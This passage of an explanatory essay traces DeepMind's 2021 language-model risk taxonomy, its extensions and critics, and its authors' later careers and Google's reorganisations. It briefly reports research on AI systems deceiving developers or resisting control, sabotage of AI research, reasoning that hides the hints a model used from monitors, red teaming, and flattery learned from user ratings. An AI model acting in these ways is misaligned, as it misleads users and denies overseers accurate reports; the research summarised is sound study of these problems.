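The repository's creators started with the 2022 version of DeepMind's list. The list and its related papers were among the most cited in their review, its categories were among the most comprehensive, and its authors had already revised it several times. Its main drawback was that it covered only language models, while the repository covers AI in general.

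The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance in AI development. The team added attacks to the domain on privacy, and competition and governance to the one on socioeconomic harm. For failures of AI systems they created a new domain, which covers:

- AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones
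- dangerous capabilities, such as deception or developing weapons
- unreliable performance
- decisions that nobody can explain
- the welfare and rights of AI systems that might be sentient
- risks from many AI systems interacting

The current version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six of these domains closely follow DeepMind's areas, but this is weak evidence that the original areas were right. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their starting scheme affects how they see everything they sort with it. A team that began with a list of catastrophic risks might have produced different domains.

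The team also classified the risks separately by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system brings about the risk, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after release. This reduces but doesn't remove the overlap between the six areas. Malicious use is still its own domain, so AI-generated disinformation could go there or under misinformation. The researchers put each such risk where it seemed most relevant. One person usually made the decision, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would agree.

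### Did the list leave out the biggest dangers?

The new domain supports the objection that the 2021 paper left out dangers from advanced AI itself. An AI system that deceives its developers or resists human control has no obvious place in the six areas. Such a system may cause harm without a malicious user, and the harm may have little to do with false statements or misplaced trust.

More than three-quarters of the documents in the MIT review mention something in the new domain. That figure overstates the agreement about advanced AI, because the domain also includes ordinary unreliability and decisions that are hard to explain. Most of the documents are recent, so their authors had seen more capable systems than DeepMind's researchers had in 2021.

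Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind called their list of risks "merely a starting point" that would need updating. They referred readers to other work on AI safety and superintelligence for the long-term risks they had excluded, and did so again in the 2022 version.

The paper's date is a reasonable defence of its omissions, since it was published alongside Gopher, a model that couldn't reliably answer questions about tennis. But the date doesn't explain everything the MIT team had to add. One addition, competition between developers, didn't depend on future technology, and Bender and colleagues had already written about the race to build larger models.

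The defence also gets weaker with each revision. In 2023 the authors defined harms to human autonomy to include AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control". But none of the four risks under that heading is about an AI system escaping control, and Rauh and colleagues left the phrase out of their definition in 2024. By then leading AI companies were publishing plans for such risks, so leaving them out looks more like a choice about scope than a result of when the list was first written.

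The 2023 paper argued that its three layers could serve both researchers who study present harms and those who worry about extreme future ones. That seems right, because the layers are a way to test for a risk that someone has already named. They would work just as well with the MIT team's longer list.

### What the public worries about

In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) used the six areas to compare researchers' concerns with those of other people. They gathered 1,580 ethics statements from papers published in 2022 and 2023 by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for language technology, and surveyed 200 people. They chose the 2021 classification because it covered most of the concerns they had collected and described each area at length.

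Fifty-five concerns didn't fit, and 81% of them came only from the survey. Some were about accountability and transparency. Others were about AI becoming conscious, autonomous or dominant, so the objection about advanced AI isn't confined to specialists. About a quarter of the survey's non-professional users mentioned unemployment, which appeared in only 10 of the 1,580 ethics statements.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people online without recording where they lived, so it can't show what the public as a whole thinks. The gap over jobs may also be smaller than it looks, because researchers write ethics statements about their own papers. Someone who has built a slightly better translation program may worry about unemployment but not think it relevant to that program's ethics statement.

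Karamolegkou and colleagues also put disinformation under misinformation, and surveillance and censorship under information hazards, whereas DeepMind's 2021 paper classes all three as malicious uses. Their totals for each area therefore can't be compared directly with anyone else's.

### Similar lists that may owe it nothing

Many other risk lists look like the DeepMind one, but similarity is poor evidence of influence. The Allen Institute for AI's catalogue of 26 resources, *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, includes the 2021 and 2023 papers alongside lists from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before releasing its Llama 2 model, Meta checked it for unqualified medical, financial and legal advice. This resembles DeepMind's entry on bad information in medicine and law, but any company releasing a chatbot might think to check for such advice.

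Some of the overlap can't come from borrowing from DeepMind, because the catalogue includes a report on malicious uses of AI that came out in 2018, three years before the DeepMind paper. Other company lists have a different emphasis. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI named four catastrophic risks: cyber attacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. DeepMind's 2021 list has no entry for model autonomy.

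## Where the authors went and what they have led

In the five years since the paper, some of its 23 authors have left DeepMind for rival companies, universities and the British government. Several who worked on ethics stayed at the lab, which became Google DeepMind in 2023 when Google merged it with its Brain team. The table gives the last documented post of 11 authors.

| Author | Last documented post | Date |
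|---|---|---|
| Laura Weidinger | Staff research scientist, Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| William Isaac | Staff research scientist, DeepMind | Between 2021 and 2025 |
| Julia Haas | Researcher, DeepMind | 2022 |
| Iason Gabriel | Leader of a team on the social effects of artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind | 2026 |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Researcher in the same field, Google DeepMind, on leave from Carnegie Mellon University | Mid-2026 |
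| Maribeth Rauh | Researcher, Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | 2025 |
| Mia Glaese | Researcher, OpenAI | 2024 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Researcher, Anthropic | 2025 |
| Abeba Birhane | Head of the AI Accountability Lab, Trinity College Dublin | 2024 |
| Myra Cheng | Researcher, Stanford University | 2026 |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

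### Weidinger, Isaac and the testing of models

Weidinger turned the 2021 paper's list of risks into a research programme on testing. The biography for her 2024 talk *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of AI systems* describes her as leading research at Google DeepMind. Her website lists contributions to Gopher, the rule-following chatbot Sparrow and Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) later worked on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Their project, *STAR*, put into practice the 2021 paper's point about who is best placed to recognise a stereotype.

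Red teamers who choose their own attacks may all try the same obvious ones. STAR gives them instructions made from a template, in which researchers fill in details such as the rule to break and the group to target. This lets the researchers spread the attempts across many kinds of harm and see more precisely where a model fails. People from the targeted group then help judge the model's answers.

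Isaac is the last author of both STAR and the 2023 paper on three layers of testing. The last author of a machine-learning paper is often a senior researcher who oversaw the work, so he probably had a large part in directing both. In March 2021, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group described him as a senior research scientist on DeepMind's Ethics and Society Team, working on fairness and governance (HRDAG, 2021). He sat on the group's advisory board until 2025. A Simons Foundation profile from his time on that board, *William Isaac*, gives the more senior title in the table.

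### Gabriel on whose values to follow

Gabriel taught philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to MINT Lab's *Iason Gabriel*. He joined DeepMind in 2017. At the time, "AI safety" researchers worried about a future superintelligence, while "AI ethics" researchers worried about present harms such as biased facial recognition. His 2020 paper was an attempt to bring the two together, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarizes a newspaper profile.

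In that paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel divides alignment into two problems. Engineers have to get a machine to follow a set of values, and someone has to choose the values. He thinks the choice is harder, because people disagree deeply about morality. He doesn't want designers to pick the moral theory they believe is true and build it in. He wants principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, and he considers three ways of finding them:

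- **Look for existing agreement.** People from different moral traditions may all support basic human rights, for different reasons.
- **Ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position.** Someone who might turn out to be rich or poor has a reason to choose rules that are fair to both. This idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Combine people's actual views.** This could involve voting or public deliberation.

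None of these methods settles much without further argument. Human rights rule out helping a torturer, but they give little guidance on how frank a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving. A vote can favour a majority at a minority's expense. A practical problem is that the developer usually decides which method to use.

### Four parties to one request

Gabriel and a large team developed this further in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 267-page report whose co-authors include Weidinger, Isaac and Rauh. It covers systems that plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, such as those needed to book a trip. The team treats alignment as a relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense.

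Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to find a tenant for an empty flat, and to ignore any applicants with children.

- The landlord wants the flat let quickly, to people without children.
- The developer earns a commission if the assistant uses a partner's letting service, which costs the landlord more than its rivals.
- Training has rewarded the system for answers that users rate highly, so it tends to approve of whatever the landlord proposes.
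- Families need somewhere to live, and society has an interest in fair access to housing, which the law protects in many places.

If the assistant simply obeys, families are harmed. If it uses the partner's service without mentioning the commission, the developer gains at the landlord's expense. If it praises the landlord's plan, it may get a good rating but leave him facing a legal claim. An assistant can also favour society too much, for instance by reporting him to the authorities over one remark without first telling him that the plan may be illegal.

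A reasonable assistant would choose the service that best suited the landlord, disclose any commission, consider families on the same terms as everyone else and explain why, and the landlord would still get a tenant.

Discrimination law largely settles this example. If the landlord instead wanted to avoid musicians, the law might not help, and the answer would depend on how much a quiet building matters compared with a drummer's search for a home. Gabriel's account helps identify who might lose, but the word "disproportionately" doesn't specify how much each party should get. The developer also has an advantage over the other parties because it trains the system and decides what counts as a fair balance.

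The four-way account covers flattery more clearly than the 2021 classification did. Gabriel calls it "social reward hacking", meaning that a system trained to please its user learns to flatter instead of help. Cheng's experiments later measured some of the effects of flattery.

### The authors who left

Irving, Glaese and Uesato moved to other organisations but continued to work on problems they had studied at DeepMind.

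Irving took his idea of debates between AI systems, with a human judge, to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, with Irving as a co-author, ask what a company would need to establish before letting an AI system do AI research, if the worry is that the system might sabotage it. Their argument has four steps:

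1. The system has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

The second step matters most, because a system could also win debates by misleading the judge. The 2021 paper left out this kind of risk.

Glaese had led the work on Sparrow. At OpenAI she co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which describes how to teach a model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Sparrow's training had relied more on people judging whether the chatbot had broken a rule.

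Uesato co-wrote *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of whether a model's written reasoning reveals how it reached an answer. The researchers added hints to test questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Developers who rely on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour could therefore miss much of it.

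### Criticism from outside and influence from inside

Birhane launched the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin in November 2024. It studies topics including corporate capture, the influence companies gain over the research and rules meant to hold them to account.

In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared two public collections of images and captions, one with 400 million pairs and one with about two billion. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, so making a dataset larger doesn't necessarily reduce its problems. The team could do this work from outside only because LAION, a non-profit organisation, had made its data public. DeepMind never released the data it used to train Gopher, so outsiders couldn't check it in the same way.

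The Next Web reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly because of Gabriel's work at DeepMind. An academic outside the company could have recommended this but would have had no say in the training.

That is real influence, though Google probably gave up little by making the change. Advice to delay or cancel an important product would better test an ethics team's power. Much of Google's future now depends on DeepMind, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis has described the competition in AI as "wartime", so Google would lose a lot by following such advice. Ethics research can also help sell products. Google Workspace's 2025 interview with Gabriel, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel*, mentions three of Google's new AI offerings in its introduction.

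DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews its work. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, two executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chair the council, which judges projects against Google's own AI principles. Executives that senior may be able to change a project, but they also answer to the company that wants to release it.

King has compared AI to a knife, whose maker can't control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison fits Google's Gemma models fairly well because anyone can download them, but it doesn't fit Gemini, which Google runs on its own computers, where it can refuse requests or close an account.

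Company researchers can examine a model before its release, but their employer may control what they publish, as the dispute over "Stochastic Parrots" showed at Google. Outsiders can publish what they like, but only about what they are able to see. Joint work helps a little. Weidinger and Rauh wrote a 2024 guide to responsible model development with researchers from many other institutions, according to the computer science bibliography dblp.

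### The reorganisations of 2024 and 2026

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. In a note titled *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that this would put them closer to where Google builds its models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to the company's central Trust and Safety group. Pichai also told employees in the note that "this is a business" and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". An ethics researcher might reasonably wonder which issues counted as disruptive, though Pichai also said he wanted to keep a culture of open discussion.

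On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Pichai. The year was already tense. Several employees had said publicly that they resigned over an April deal allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

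Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The responsibility unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026), a newsletter's summary of the Journal's report.

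Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

Google may be right about coordination, since a single group can apply the same standards to every product and executives may hear it more easily. But Google doesn't answer the objection about access, which its reasoning in 2024 supports. If being near the model builders helped responsibility teams, moving away from them should put those teams at a disadvantage.

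The objection about independence is also plausible, since a lobbying division has a direct interest in how risky the company's models appear to governments. But DeepMind hadn't kept the two functions entirely apart before. According to Stanford's undated biography *Tom Lue*, the DeepMind vice-president is in charge of public policy and legal work as well as the frontier AI safety and governance teams. The new arrangement may mostly extend an existing one.

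DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September. The article reported a plan, so it can't show whether the unit has kept its access to unreleased models or its freedom to report bad results.

None of the 23 authors is known to have moved with the unit, although its research on chatbots' psychological effects overlaps with subjects that Weidinger and Gabriel have studied. The ethics researchers may have been in one of the groups that stayed.

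On 16 September DeepMind launched another outlet for work on AI and society, the DeepMind Institute, which Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, describes as a place to ask what follows AGI. Its first essays covered subjects such as economic policy and the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Its named writers include Hassabis and his fellow co-founder Shane Legg, but none of the 2021 paper's authors is named on the four credited essays at the top of its front page.
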